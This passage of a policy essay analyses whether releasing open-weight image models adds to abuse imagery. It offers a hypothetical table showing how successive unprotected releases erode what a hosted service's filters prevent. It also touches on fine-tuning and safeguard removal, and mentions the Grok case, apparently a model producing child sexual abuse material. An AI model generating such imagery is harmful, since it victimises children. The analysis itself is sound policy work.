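For intimate images, the existing risk includes Photoshop, undressing apps and lax hosted services, and the defences include criminal law and removal by platforms. The framework avoids blaming a new model for every abusive picture made with it, since some of the people making them would otherwise have used another tool. It also requires defenders of a release to provide evidence. Mostaque's defence of Stable Diffusion covered the framework's second step but not its fourth.

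The difficulty is that the existing risk depends on earlier releases. Suppose that a user whom a hosted service has refused knows of any particular unprotected alternative with probability q, independently of the others, and succeeds if he knows at least one. With k alternatives,

d = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

The table takes q as 0.2 and assumes that the hosted service's own filters miss one attempt in ten. All the numbers are hypothetical.

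| Unprotected alternatives | d | Cases the hosted service prevents, per 1,000 attempts | Reduction caused by the latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 900 | none |
| 1 | 0.20 | 720 | 180 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 295 | 74 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 97 | 24 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 10 | 3 |

The developer of the twentieth model can truthfully say that its release allows only three more cases in 1,000, and the developer of the nineteenth could have said much the same. Yet the twenty releases together have reduced the number of cases prevented from 900 to 10, even though the hosted service has not changed its filters. Each capable open release can therefore make the displacement claim truer for every gated service, and the next developer can cite that claim as a reason to skip safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues warn of this when they call the cat-out-of-the-bag argument "a pretext to engage in a race to the bottom".

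The same arithmetic helps explain the British piracy results. Removing one of 20 alternatives prevents about three more cases, a change researchers would struggle to detect. Removing 15 raises the number prevented from 10 to 295. Nobody can withdraw published weights, but most people know of a model through a website or an app, which companies can shut down.

Real models differ from one another, although the formula treats them as interchangeable. A few famous ones, such as Stable Diffusion and Wan, account for much of the abuse, so their developers' decisions matter far more than those of a little-known laboratory. A new model can also add a lot of risk even when 20 older ones exist, if it makes much more convincing pictures or runs on a cheaper computer. An open-weight model with effective built-in safeguards is an alternative only for people who can remove the safeguards or find a copy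 without them.

One way to deal with the moving baseline is to assess a release twice, first against the tools available today and then by considering what would happen if every developer of a similar model took the same amount of care. Black Forest Labs approximated the first assessment when it had competitors' models tested alongside FLUX.2. A careless release could look harmless in the first assessment and do badly in the second.

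Some supporters of open models accept that the balance differs for images of children. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, co-wrote *Video Deepfake Abuse*. In June 2026 she took the view that CSAM is the one clear case in which closed models are safer. The Internet Watch Foundation's findings about fine-tuning on photographs of real abuse also suggest that closed models are safer for CSAM, but only if their operators refuse to generate it, as the Grok case showed.

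Drawing the line at CSAM is hard to justify on technical grounds, because fine-tuning works the same way on photographs of adults. The stronger argument is that limiting a model that can produce sexual images of adults also restricts some lawful and consensual uses, while nobody has a legitimate use for a model that produces sexual images of children, apart from the few organisations that test for this capability.
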